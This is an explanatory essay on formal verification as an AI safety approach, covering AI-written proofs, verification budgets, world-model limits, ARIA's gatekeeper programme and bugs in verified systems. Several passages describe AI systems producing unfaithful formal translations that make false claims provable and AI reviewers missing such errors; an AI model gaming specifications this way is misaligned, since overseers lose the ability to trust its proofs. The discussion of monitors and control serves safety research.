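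The agent wrote a function in Rocq for each instruction, along with theorems about it. For an instruction that jumps to a calculated address and saves the return address, the agent proved that both addresses are correct, that the last bit of the new address is zero and that nothing else in the machine changes. When a proof failed, Rocq showed what remained to be proved, and the agent could change either the proof or the program, whereas someone verifying a finished product can usually change only the proof.

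The run took less than 30 minutes and used about 21 million tokens. The agent produced 937 lines of definitions and 922 lines of theorems and proofs, or about one line of proof per line of program, compared with 23 for seL4. A tool then translated the definitions into 2,848 lines of C++.

Part of the difference is that the agent could choose a program that is easy to reason about. It stored the imitated machine's memory as a list of addresses and values. Proofs about such a list are simple, but finding a value takes longer as the list grows. An engineer who cared about speed would probably use an array. Fang and Xiong also rely on the translation into C++ being correct. The AI wrote both the theorems and the program, so a misreading of the requirements could affect both. The finished interpreter passed 265 tests and ran on 98.2 million fuzzing inputs without crashing.

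The choice of verification tool can decide whether a project succeeds. When Fang and Xiong repeated the task with Dafny, the agent wrote 2,070 lines but didn't finish verifying them within 30 minutes. Dafny's solver gave no useful explanation when it ran out of time, so the agent kept guessing. This was a single run, and other tasks favour solvers. *Running Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verina Benchmark*, a blog post from January 2026, describes a program that changes two entries of an array. Opus 4.5 couldn't find the long Lean proof that the other entries stay the same, though according to the post, a solver like Dafny's can prove this easily without help.

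Verina is a benchmark for generating machine-verifiable code. In these tests, models received 189 finished Lean programs with specifications and had to prove that the programs met them. The best specialised models solved about 11% with up to 64 correction attempts, and Opus 4.5 did roughly as well with 16. The proofs about Signal and CPython show that AI has improved a great deal since then, so these scores are a poor guide to current ability.

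A test in *Natural Synthesis* comes closer to joint generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro received English descriptions of 57 circuits and was asked to write both a formal specification and a circuit for each. On average, about 34 of the circuits satisfied the model's own specification, 30 satisfied one written by people, and only about 26 satisfied both. The problems were deliberately large, and the conventional tools had solved only 19 of them when given the formal specifications.

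### Building only what can be proved safe

One objection to proving systems safe is that Turing's theorem on the halting problem rules out a method that can judge every program. Omohundro replies that nobody needs such a method, because people and AI can design systems that they can prove safe and refuse to use any others. He compares this to bridge building, where engineers don't have to predict how every conceivable structure would behave because they build the kinds of bridge for which they have reliable rules.

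Rocq already works this way. It accepts a function for use in proofs only if the function always finishes, which it can often confirm by checking that each step works on something smaller than the last. Some harmless functions fail this test. For example, a function that follows the Collatz rule until it reaches 1 has no obvious quantity that shrinks at every step, so Rocq would reject it without a proof of the Collatz conjecture. A programmer could get it accepted by making it stop after a million steps, but then it would give no answer for a number that takes longer.

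Omohundro's reply is correct about the theorem, but whether it is enough in practice depends on how many useful systems people can build under this restriction. He expects the transition to be difficult because systems not designed for verification will remain open to attack until they are replaced.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, supports using AI to write verified software but rejects the idea that such software could replace generally capable AI. He calls that plan uncompetitive because he doesn't think explicit programs will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. People would still use unverified AI for those tasks, and somebody would have to manage the risks.

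He also thinks an AI that only builds tools would not stay limited to that. A user could turn it into an agent with just a few lines of code that repeatedly ask it for a robot's best next action and have the robot carry it out. Omohundro's answer would be to make the robot refuse any action that lacks a proof. This works only if every robot that could do serious harm has such a check.

In earlier projects, designing for verification reduced performance in some areas but not in others. Amazon's verified authorisation engine outperformed the one it replaced, so verified software can compete when the task has precise rules. In image recognition, networks trained to be easier to verify were less accurate than ordinary ones, and an explicit program for recognising people in photographs would probably do much worse still.

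### When a verification budget becomes lost capability

Suppose a company lets a warehouse robot use only controllers that its verifier can prove safe within an hour. The AI proposes three:

| Controller | Orders per hour | Time to prove safe |
|---|---|---|
| One robot at a time | 40 | 1 minute |
| Two robots that share aisles | 60 | 3 hours |
| Ten robots that constantly adjust to each other | 100 | No proof after a week |

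The company has to use the first controller, so it gives up 60 orders an hour. Its spending on verification stays low because the verifier runs for at most an hour on each proposal. The computing bill alone would make verification look cheap, since it doesn't include the lost orders.

The lost capability is V − V(B), where V is the value of the best proposal and V(B) is the value of the best one the verifier can prove safe within a budget B. In the example, it is 100 − 40 = 60. Raising the budget to three hours would reduce the loss to 40. If a better AI then proposed a controller that handled 300 orders an hour but had no proof, the loss would rise to 240, even though the robots were working as well as before.

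Better proof-writing, however, reduces the time needed for verification. If it cut the three-hour proof to 30 minutes, the company could use the second controller without a larger budget. An AI that knows the budget can also search for designs that are both fast and easy to prove safe, instead of choosing the fastest one without knowing whether a proof exists. It might find that ten robots can handle 90 orders an hour if each stays in its own part of the warehouse, a design that would take far less work to verify.

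The synthesis competition gives a rough idea of how a fixed time limit restricts what people can build. With an hour for each specification, the best conventional tool left 289 of the 1,586 problems unsolved. Fang and Xiong's 30-minute limit had a harsher effect on the Dafny version of their interpreter, since a user who insisted on a complete proof would have received nothing. The same limit did not affect the user of the Rocq version.

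A company has more reason to accept such a loss if its competitors must accept it too. If a rival can legally run the unproved controller at 100 orders an hour, a company limited to 40 will be under pressure to raise its budget, weaken its specification or make an exception. Raising the budget preserves the guarantee, but the other two responses keep verification within budget only by proving less.

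## Whether an accurate world model can still be checked

A company can also stay within its verification budget by simplifying the world model. A less detailed model takes less work to check, but a proof can't cover a danger that the model leaves out. The car with the overheated brakes hit the wall while obeying its speed limit because its model had no variable for brake temperature. An engineer could add variables for brake temperature, worn tyres and wet roads, but each one adds to the work of checking. AI-written proofs, coarse limits and synthesis also start from a world model, so they involve the same trade-off between detail and ease of checking.

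### Twelve variables on a grid

Twelve numbers describe the motion of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Three give its position, three its velocity, three the angles at which it tilts and turns, and three how fast it is rotating. A model checker needs a finite list of states. If an engineer divides the range of each number into 100 intervals, the resulting grid has 100¹², or 10²⁴, cells. A computer that checked a billion cells per second would need about 32 million years to check them all.

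With only ten values for each number, the grid has 10¹² cells and the check takes about 17 minutes. But if the drone flies in a room ten metres long, each cell is a metre wide, so a drone 5 centimetres from the wall falls in the same cell as one 95 centimetres away. A cautious verifier has to treat both as possible collisions.

Halving the width of every cell multiplies the number of cells by 2¹², or 4,096. Adding the wind speed in three directions, at 100 values each, multiplies it by a million. This is state explosion again, but here it comes from describing a single machine more accurately, and it can happen even if the proposer's plan stays the same.

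### Why no method works for every hybrid system

Many machines change continuously but switch abruptly between rules. Engineers call them hybrid systems. A heated room cools smoothly until the thermostat turns the heater on, then warms until the thermostat turns it off. The car with a backup controller is another example.

The basic safety question, called reachability, is whether the system can ever get from its starting states to a forbidden one. No algorithm can answer this for every hybrid system, even if we consider only systems in which every quantity rises or falls at a constant rate.

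To see why, suppose a full one-litre tank stands for the number 0, half a litre for 1, a quarter of a litre for 2, and so on. To add one, the system drains tank A at two litres a minute while filling an empty tank B at one litre a minute, and stops when A is empty. B then holds half as much as A did. Swapping the two rates doubles the amount, which subtracts one. A switch that responds only to a full tank can test whether the number is 0.

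So two tanks can act as a counter that stores any whole number. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that a machine with two such counters can carry out any computation. No verifier can always tell whether four tanks and their switches will ever reach a setting labelled "finished", because such a verifier could also tell whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

The proof assumes perfectly accurate tanks, but at a count of 85 the tank would hold less than one molecule of water. As with programs, a verifier can also return "not proved" when it can't find an answer. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out verifying many real machines, but any tool for hybrid systems will sometimes fail or have to approximate.

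### Approximations that can only err on the safe side

Most tools for physical systems avoid the grid by calculating an enclosure, a simple shape that contains every state the machine could be in at a given time and may also contain states it couldn't be in. If no enclosure contains a forbidden state, the machine is safe.

The excess can grow quickly. For example, when a weight bounces on a spring without friction, the graph of its speed against its position is a circle, in suitable units. If the weight could start anywhere in a small square on that graph, then after an eighth of a bounce the square has turned by 45 degrees, and the smallest upright square around it is about 1.4 times as wide. If the tool repeats this every eighth of a bounce, starting each time from the enlarged square, the enclosure is 16 times as wide after one full bounce and 256 times as wide after two, although the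 true set of states hasn't grown. A tool can use shapes that rotate with the motion, but more flexible shapes take more computation.

An enclosure is a kind of abstraction, which is a simpler model that leaves out detail. An abstraction is sound if it allows everything the detailed model allows, though it may also allow things that can't happen. A proof of safety in a sound abstraction therefore applies to the detailed model too, but an accident found in the abstraction may be a false alarm.

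*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* relies heavily on this idea. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can be accurate without being exact, and accuracy is enough for a safety proof. The model can likewise allow for any wind up to a maximum speed without predicting the gusts. Wider margins are more likely to cover what really happens, but they also cause the verifier to reject more proposals that are actually safe.

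### Adding detail only where it is needed

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement is a way to find a suitable level of detail automatically. It starts with a very coarse model and uses each false alarm to decide which details to add.

Suppose the warehouse robot leaves its charging dock only when its battery is at least 40% full, and a trip uses at most 30 percentage points. The specification is that the battery must never run out in an aisle. A detailed model with two locations and 101 levels of charge has 202 states.

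The tool begins by ignoring the robot's charge, which leaves two states, "in the dock" and "in an aisle". Since this simplified model allows any charge in either place, the model checker reports that the robot could leave the dock and run out of power. The tool then replays this accident in the detailed model. It would report the accident and stop if it could happen there, but a robot that leaves with at least 40% charge returns with at least 10%, so the alarm is false.

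The tool next identifies which missing fact made the accident seem possible. Here the model needs to distinguish charges below 10%, from 10% to 39%, and of 40% or more, which gives it six states. The robot can leave only when its charge is in the highest band, and the charge can't fall into the lowest band during a trip, so the model checker finds no accident and the proof is complete. Six states would still be enough if the detailed model recorded the charge to a thousandth of a percent.

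This process doesn't always end. Suppose the robot keeps one count of its boxes in its controller and another on a display. It adds one to both counts when it loads a box and subtracts one from both when it unloads a box. After loading, it unloads boxes until the controller's count is zero. The specification is that the display must then also show zero. If the tool starts by ignoring both counts, it finds a false alarm in which the robot carries one box. The tool can rule this out by recording whether each count is 1. The next false alarm involves two boxes, the one after that three, and so on.

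Donaldson warns that refinement can go on like this without ever reaching a proof. The proof needs the fact that the two counts are always equal. A language model could probably suggest this fact, and the tool would only need to confirm that loading and unloading a box both keep the counts equal. Better AI could therefore make detailed models easier to check by finding good abstractions, if such abstractions exist.

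### What current tools prove about learned controllers

An annual competition tests how well verification tools handle neural networks that control physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 problems. Each problem includes equations for a machine, a trained network that steers it, a range of starting states and a specification. The tools have to bound the machine's motion and the network's decisions together, because each affects the other.

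These are some of the results for three of the tools, which all ran on the same server:

| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved |
| Double pendulum | 4 | Not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
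| Same robot, training for robustness | 4 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

CORA verified a neural network's control of a quadrotor in 33 seconds, although a grid of the quadrotor's possible states would have 10²⁴ cells. The network had three layers of 64 neurons and had to bring the quadrotor to a height of about one metre within five seconds. Along each axis, the quadrotor could start up to 0.4 metres from the origin, with a speed of up to 0.4 metres per second. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour and had to divide these starting states into 1,024 groups. JuliaReach could complete the proof only when the range of each starting position and speed was a hundred times narrower.

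No tool solved the spacecraft docking problem, even though it has only four variables. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the spacecraft's distance from the target. The margin is also small. When the spacecraft starts from the nearest point at the fastest permitted starting speed, it is already within 2% of the limit, so even a slight overestimate causes a false alarm. CORA's enclosure grew out of control even though simulations of the spacecraft looked stable. JuliaReach succeeded after halving the range of starting speeds.

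The number of variables is therefore a poor guide to how long checking takes. Training can matter more, since CORA verified the robustly trained robot about 180 times as fast as the ordinary one. This supports designing systems to be verifiable.

However, none of the networks has more than about a thousand neurons, and the proofs cover only seconds of motion. The quadrotor's equations also leave out wind and air resistance. Rerunning the 12 problems used in 2025 produced almost the same set of solved and unsolved cases, although JuliaReach was up to three and a half times as fast as before on some of them.

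Tools can check much larger models if the equations are linear. In a linear model, doubling a cause doubles its effect, and the effects of separate causes add up, so a tool can calculate the worst case without trying every combination. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) describes a block of material that is hot in one corner. The tools had to bound the highest temperature its centre would reach. The model tracks the temperature at many points in the block, and adding points makes it more accurate.

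With 1,000 points, CORA took 3 seconds and computed a highest temperature of about 0.030, on a scale where the hot corner starts at around 1. With 8,000 points, it took 22 seconds and computed 0.017. With 125,000, it took 20 minutes and computed 0.012. No tool solved the version with a million points.

If the specification required the centre to stay below 0.02, the 1,000-point model would raise a false alarm. The next model would avoid it but take another 22 seconds to compute. The coarse model errs on the safe side here, but using fewer points does not guarantee that. To trust it for a safety proof, an engineer would need a bound on its error.

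The linear results probably don't depend on expert tuning, because CORA also handled a randomly generated linear system with 5,000 variables in 27 seconds, which its developers had not seen beforehand. But many of the systems people want AI to control, including the quadrotor, are nonlinear.

Ammann hopes to avoid calculating enclosures for the hardest cases, such as a neural network that controls a power grid. An AI could instead train a second network as a certificate. For example, the certificate might calculate a quantity that behaves like energy and always falls until the grid is stable. The verifier would need to confirm only that the quantity falls from every relevant state, so errors would not build up over time. Covering all those states would still get harder as variables are added.

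### Proofs about biology

Better tools can't help if nobody knows what to put in the model. Andrew Dickson, one of the main critics whom *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers, argues that nobody knows this for the most serious threats from AI.

Proofs apply to systems of symbols, but Dickson points out that biology has no complete set of rules to turn into symbols. To prove a new virus harmless, someone would have to simulate several years of its behavior inside a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

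Dickson also thinks the starting data can't be obtained. Scientists at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson adds that such proofs would be extremely valuable even without AI, yet nobody has produced one for a drone or a DNA synthesiser. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander but proved nothing about the landing.

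Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. He thinks proving that DNA is safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and he thinks the proof would also require quantum chemistry.

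*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which represents only some of the people behind the framework, argues that a proof doesn't need to predict the course of an illness. To guarantee that a virus can't infect anyone, it is enough to show that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus into a cell. The model would cover a patch of cell surface with a radius of 100 nanometres instead of a whole body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, since they have to enter cells too.

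This greatly reduces the amount of checking. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells displayed 3,000, a computer could check the 90,000 pairs separately. But each check would need a reliable upper limit on how strongly the two molecules can interact, and by the reply's own account, the full scheme is too hard for current technology.

The model could also be unsound. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the surface of human cells, so a model that included the proteins but not their sugars could certify a flu virus as harmless. The scheme also doesn't cover a virus that destroys crops or a toxin that acts without entering cells. Designers can safely leave details out of a model only if they know which ones don't matter. In biology, that requires much of the knowledge that Hatfield-Dodds considers missing.

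The framework's defenders have a better answer about starting data, which is that a model can use ranges instead of exact measurements. The quadrotor proof, for example, covers every starting position in a cube 0.8 metres wide. But wide ranges make checking harder. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only with drastically narrower starting ranges, and CORA could verify a problem about balancing a pole on a cart only with starting ranges cut to 40% of their original width.

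Wide ranges become useless in chaotic systems, where small differences grow quickly. If an uncertainty of one millimetre doubles at every step, it exceeds a kilometre after 20 steps. The reply therefore recommends the approach for fields with well-understood science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

Dickson is right that nobody has proved that a real drone will never crash. The competition includes proofs about drones and cars, but they apply only if the equations are right. The reply's main protection against wrong equations is run-time monitoring with a backup controller. The reply's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The engineers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three springs and had no proven limit on the error. A monitor could detect when the ball stopped behaving as the model predicted. This would work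 well in table tennis, where a mistake loses a point, but not for a released virus, because no backup could recall it.

Hatfield-Dodds's suggestion to study threats directly also relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong. According to the reply, a formal model at least makes such beliefs explicit, so others can inspect them. That is an advantage over an AI safety test with unwritten assumptions, but the beliefs may still be wrong.

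Dickson expects AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models. The defenders expect it to help with both, for example by suggesting parts of a model or finding surprising consequences that reveal a mistake. So far there is much more evidence that AI can write proofs than that it can help with models. The successes with seL4, Signal and CPython all involved software, whose behaviour people had already defined.

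### ARIA moves from power grids to software

ARIA originally intended its Safeguarded AI programme to test these methods on physical and social systems. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits, for example when balancing electricity grids or improving clinical trials. ARIA asked its theory teams for a mathematical language that could soundly overapproximate a wide range of these domains. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

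In November 2025, David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, told ARIA that the programme would move from a narrow focus on controlling physical systems to building more general tools for verification. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. It could protect the connections used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send data over the internet instead of private wires.

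Ammann, who had taken over as director by May 2026, gives two reasons for the change. The first is progress in general-purpose AI, which had already led ARIA to drop its plan for specialised models, freeing £18 million for building tools. The second is that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient. It would start with cybersecurity and extend to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools matured.

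The programme's call for proposals that month offered £20 million for AI-assisted verification of security software. Three to six teams would work in eight-week cycles, spending the first six weeks building and verifying a component. A separate team would then spend a week trying to break into it, and the last week would be for reviewing the results and choosing a harder target.

The call explains that software is a more promising target because the only attacks considered are those made by "sending bits through wires", and engineers can in principle describe everything a program might do with those bits. People wrote the rules a processor follows, unlike those that govern a biological virus. Building the model still takes work because processor manuals run to hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, and two manufacturers can interpret the same passage differently.

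Restricting the model to the digital system itself also leaves out most of the harm from cyberattacks. Ammann's programme estimates that the attacks such a model covers account for only 30% to 40% of the total cost. Much of the rest involves deceiving people or tampering with the software supply chain. For example, an attacker who can't find a flaw in a verified firewall may persuade an employee to hand over a password.

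The change of target is only weak evidence for Dickson's view. ARIA doesn't report that anyone tried and failed to build a sound model of a power grid, and it still plans to fund physical applications. But Dalrymple said he chose information technology partly because engineers there learn more quickly whether something works. This fits Dickson's narrower claim that strong guarantees about the physical world won't arrive soon. The programme is due to end in 2027, with the cybersecurity projects running until that November, so little time remains for it to produce evidence against that claim.

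Keystone, a project funded through the call, shows how much the object of verification has changed. In it, Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL plan to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. A fault in that software could crash the service or let one customer see another's data.

The task has an unusually clear specification. A language model calculates its next token from its parameters and the preceding text, using a known mathematical function. Commercial software speeds up this calculation in complicated ways, and the researchers want to prove that the fast version still implements the same function. The proof doesn't require a model of the human body or the weather. But it will not cover whether the model's answers are harmful, so Keystone would protect the software that runs an AI system without limiting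 what the AI proposes.

Even here, the world model can leave out something important, such as timing. The software may store its work on the beginning of one request and reuse it when another request begins with the same text. The second answer then arrives sooner, and a stranger could use the shorter delay to guess what another customer had typed. A proof about tokens alone would not reveal the leak, because every token would still be correct. The researchers would have to add time to the model and then check the larger model.

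## How much people must still read and approve

A proof checker can't detect that a model leaves out timing or that a specification allows something its author meant to forbid. People still have to find such mistakes, even when AI writes the proofs and software checks them. Whether verification stays practical therefore depends partly on whether the amount people must read grows with the systems they verify.

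### The parts of the trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) lists its usual parts. The warehouse robot's trusted base would include most of them.

The proof checker is the same program whatever the theorem, so it doesn't grow as AI systems become more capable. Its bugs matter, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed, but each bug only has to be fixed once for all users.

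The world model describes the gates, the people and the sensors. A second warehouse of the same kind can reuse it, but a new kind of gate needs a new description.

The theorem's statement includes every definition it uses and every condition it assumes, called a hypothesis. If the theorem begins "if the gates work", it gives no guarantee when a gate is broken. The statement grows with the number of things people want to guarantee.

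The translation connects the theorem to the program that runs. A proof in Lean is about a Lean description of the robot's code, which a person or a program had to produce. A compiler then turns the code into machine instructions, and a runtime library handles jobs such as reserving memory. Proofs about machine code don't rely on the compiler, but *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) points out that people then have to trust a description of the processor and of how Linux runs a program.

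### The Signal proofs and their 26,000 trusted lines

Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal have about 250 lines for every line that people have to trust. A commenter on Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026) asked who would read six million lines of Lean, when a paperback has about 10,000. Nobody has to read the proofs, which would fill 650 paperbacks, because Lean checks them. The 26,000 trusted lines would fill fewer than three paperbacks, though they take much longer to read than the same number of lines in a novel.

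According to the company's account, which Schneier quotes, agents audited the finished proof and picked 1% of the codebase for people to look at again. Letting agents choose what people read would be risky if the agents were untrustworthy. But reviewers don't have to rely on an AI's selection, because ordinary software can list every definition that a theorem's statement depends on.

The ratio of 250 to 1 is a poor guide to how much reading a larger project would need. If the agents had written proofs twice as long, the ratio would be 500 to 1 and the reviewers would have saved no time. It is better to compare the trusted lines with the size of the program, which Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*, gives as 560 kilobytes of code. An AArch64 instruction takes four bytes, so the program has at most about 140,000 instructions,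 or roughly five for every trusted line.

Some of the trusted lines describe the processor and the rest describe Signal's security. Suppose the split is even. A program ten times as large might need no more trusted lines if its security requirements stayed the same. A program with ten times as many requirements would need about 143,000 trusted lines, which would take 1,430 hours to read at 100 lines an hour, instead of 260.

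The verified program was also much smaller than the Signal app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes it as a test program for one-to-one messaging. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) adds that the proofs leave out group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side-channel attacks, which exploit clues such as how long a calculation takes. Covering group chats would require new properties, for example that people who leave a group can't read later messages. Covering side channels would require a processor model that includes timing. In both cases, the amount of extra reading depends much more on what people want to guarantee than on the number of lines of code.

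People can check a specification by testing it as well as by reading it. The researchers also ran AlphaProof Code on old versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities. It identified the vulnerabilities and showed that those versions could not be verified. If the specification had been too weak to exclude these flaws, the proofs would have succeeded. But this test covers only the kinds of mistake that people already know about.

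### When the proof is right and the system still fails

lean-zip is the Lean version of the zlib compression library that de Moura described. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The tester removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early, and then had Claude attack it. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In nearly 106 million runs, they found no memory errors in the verified code.

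They did find one in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To store n bytes of data, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. A 64-bit number can't be larger than 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if a file's size is falsely listed as that maximum, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and may copy in far more. A 156-byte ZIP file triggered the bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

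The fuzzers also crashed lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. A small file was labelled as containing several exabytes, and the parser used that figure and ran out of memory. Nobody had proved anything about the parser, so users could have seen this gap in a complete list of what the proofs covered. The runtime bug was harder to foresee, because every compiled Lean program relies on the runtime.

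SP1 Hypercube, a virtual machine that lets one computer prove to others that it ran a program correctly, had problems in the theorems themselves. It represents each processor instruction as a set of equations. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct, and the security company Nethermind announced that they had verified 62 RISC-V instructions in Lean. Gunton, who works on Ethereum's standards for such machines, found complete and correct proofs for only 51.

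One of the other 11 was JALR, an instruction that adds two numbers and jumps to the resulting address. The RISC-V standard requires the processor to set the last binary digit of the address to zero before jumping, so a sum of 1,001 becomes 1,000. SP1 left out this step and rejected any address that wasn't divisible by four, so a legitimate program could make it crash. The Lean theorem was true, but it assumed that the original sum was divisible by four, so it didn't apply to the cases where SP1 failed. A standard set of tests found the bug, and Succinct fixed it in the next release. The bug could have stopped the service from working, but it didn't let anyone prove a false result.

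Another theorem, about an instruction that compares two numbers, proved nothing. Because of a copying mistake, it assumed that the same value was both 0 and 1, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. The instruction turned out to be correct. Four more theorems, about loading two or four bytes from memory, used a specification for loading one byte. Their proofs were also incomplete, and completing them would only have proved the wrong statements.

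An AI-assisted audit found the contradiction and the wrong specifications. The agent received the JALR bug as an example, listed every theorem with its assumptions, and judged whether each was reasonable. A person can confirm a mistake the agent finds in minutes, so AI can greatly reduce the work of finding mistakes in specifications. Confirming that an audit missed nothing is much harder.

Gunton also recommends stating a few theorems about the whole system. Each of SP1's theorems covered a single step of one kind of instruction. A reader had to combine them with unverified assumptions about memory and about the links between SP1's parts to conclude anything about a complete run.

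Cryptographic specifications can contain similar mistakes. Symbolic Software (2026) reports that libcrux, a verified cryptographic library, had the wrong rounding constant in its specification of ML-KEM, a standard for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A program proved to match this specification would compute the wrong function. Symbolic Software is in a dispute with the company behind libcrux, but anyone can check the constant against the published standard.

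### Reading what an AI-written theorem states

In the Xena post about Lean proofs, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask before believing that an AI-written Lean project proves what it is supposed to prove. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. The second is whether the code compiles. He recommends testing this in an isolated environment because AI-written code could in theory delete the user's files.

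A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, from 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proved the main theorem.

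Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem can take a lot of reading. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that aren't in Mathlib. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions behind Axiom's classification of finite simple groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

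A successful proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If the list of groups left one out, the theorem would be false and have no proof. But if one definition accidentally covered too many groups, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove. A gap in a safety specification is the second kind of mistake, so a successful proof is little reassurance that the specification has no gaps.

AI systems can introduce such mistakes while trying to complete a proof. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a test by Cornish and colleagues. A model had to translate the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated claim could be proved. In another study they cite, an agent translated graduate-level statements into Lean, and 89.5% of the translations compiled but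 only 60.5% were faithful.

AI reviewers don't reliably catch these errors. In a third study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Mainly other AIs had checked that the translations were faithful, and Lean users soon found serious errors. One user examined a book in which Meta claimed to have translated 56% of the target statements, and couldn't find any accurate translations.

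A simple way to limit the reading is to settle the statement to be proved before the AI starts. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, a participant recommends writing it in a short file that relies only on Mathlib, whose definitions experts have checked. The tool Comparator can then check the AI's proof against that file. This works well if Mathlib has the necessary definitions, but the Hodge conjecture would still need its 10,000 lines.

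### Whether a faithful translation is possible

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that translating mathematical text faithfully into a formal language is "harder than any computational problem", including deciding whether a program ever finishes.

The paper's main example is a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This is trivial if r exists, but it may not. If the equation is x + y = n, for example, x = n, y = 0 is always a solution, so there is no such n and therefore no r. Lean can still accept a translation of the passage, because its standard function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty, which makes r equal to 1.

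No algorithm can decide for every such equation whether r exists, even with the help of a device that could tell whether any program finishes. Someone can confirm that a program finishes by running it, but to confirm even one candidate for n, they would have to rule out infinitely many solutions. Bastounis and colleagues also show that other texts lead to even harder questions, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

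Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out an algorithm that is right about every text, but not one that sometimes declines to translate. An AI that required a proof that n exists before defining r would never make this mistake, but it would be unable to translate some valid definitions. Bastounis and colleagues accept that a faithful translator must sometimes decline, but they argue that it can't always know when.

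Translation is also easier than the example suggests. Anyone who knows the terms can understand the definition of n without knowing whether n exists, and can write "if there is such an n, then...". This isn't a literal translation, because it states an assumption the textbook leaves hidden, but it doesn't mislead anyone. Whether n exists is a mathematical question, and people have no general method for answering such questions either. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect human translators to do better.

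The paper's practical examples come from OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In one, a lemma in the written proof requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but they object that it doesn't confirm the written argument. That matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the proof, but the owner of a warehouse robot needs only the final theorem to be right.

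A hidden assumption in the specification, however, can be dangerous. Suppose the robot must park in the lowest-numbered empty aisle, and the aisles are numbered from 0. If every aisle has somebody in it, the same Lean function returns 0, so the formal specification requires the robot to park in aisle 0 with a person inside. The danger is that nobody thinks of this case, even though the problem is computable and ten sensor readings would show that no aisle is empty.

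Some researchers aim for translations that are usually right. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a system that turns a description of what part of a program should do into a formal assertion, using the surrounding code to help interpret the description. The researchers do not assume that there is one authoritative translation, because ordinary language is ambiguous. They measure the system's success on examples with known formal versions. A system that scored highly would save reviewers time, but somebody would still need to approve the particular assertion that a safety proof relies on.

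### One specification for many programs

People can read less if many proofs share the same specification. The strongest case for this is lf-lean, Theorem Labs' translation of a textbook, which took only about two days of human work. People designed one program that generates the specifications for all 1,276 statements, so nobody had to write or approve each one separately.

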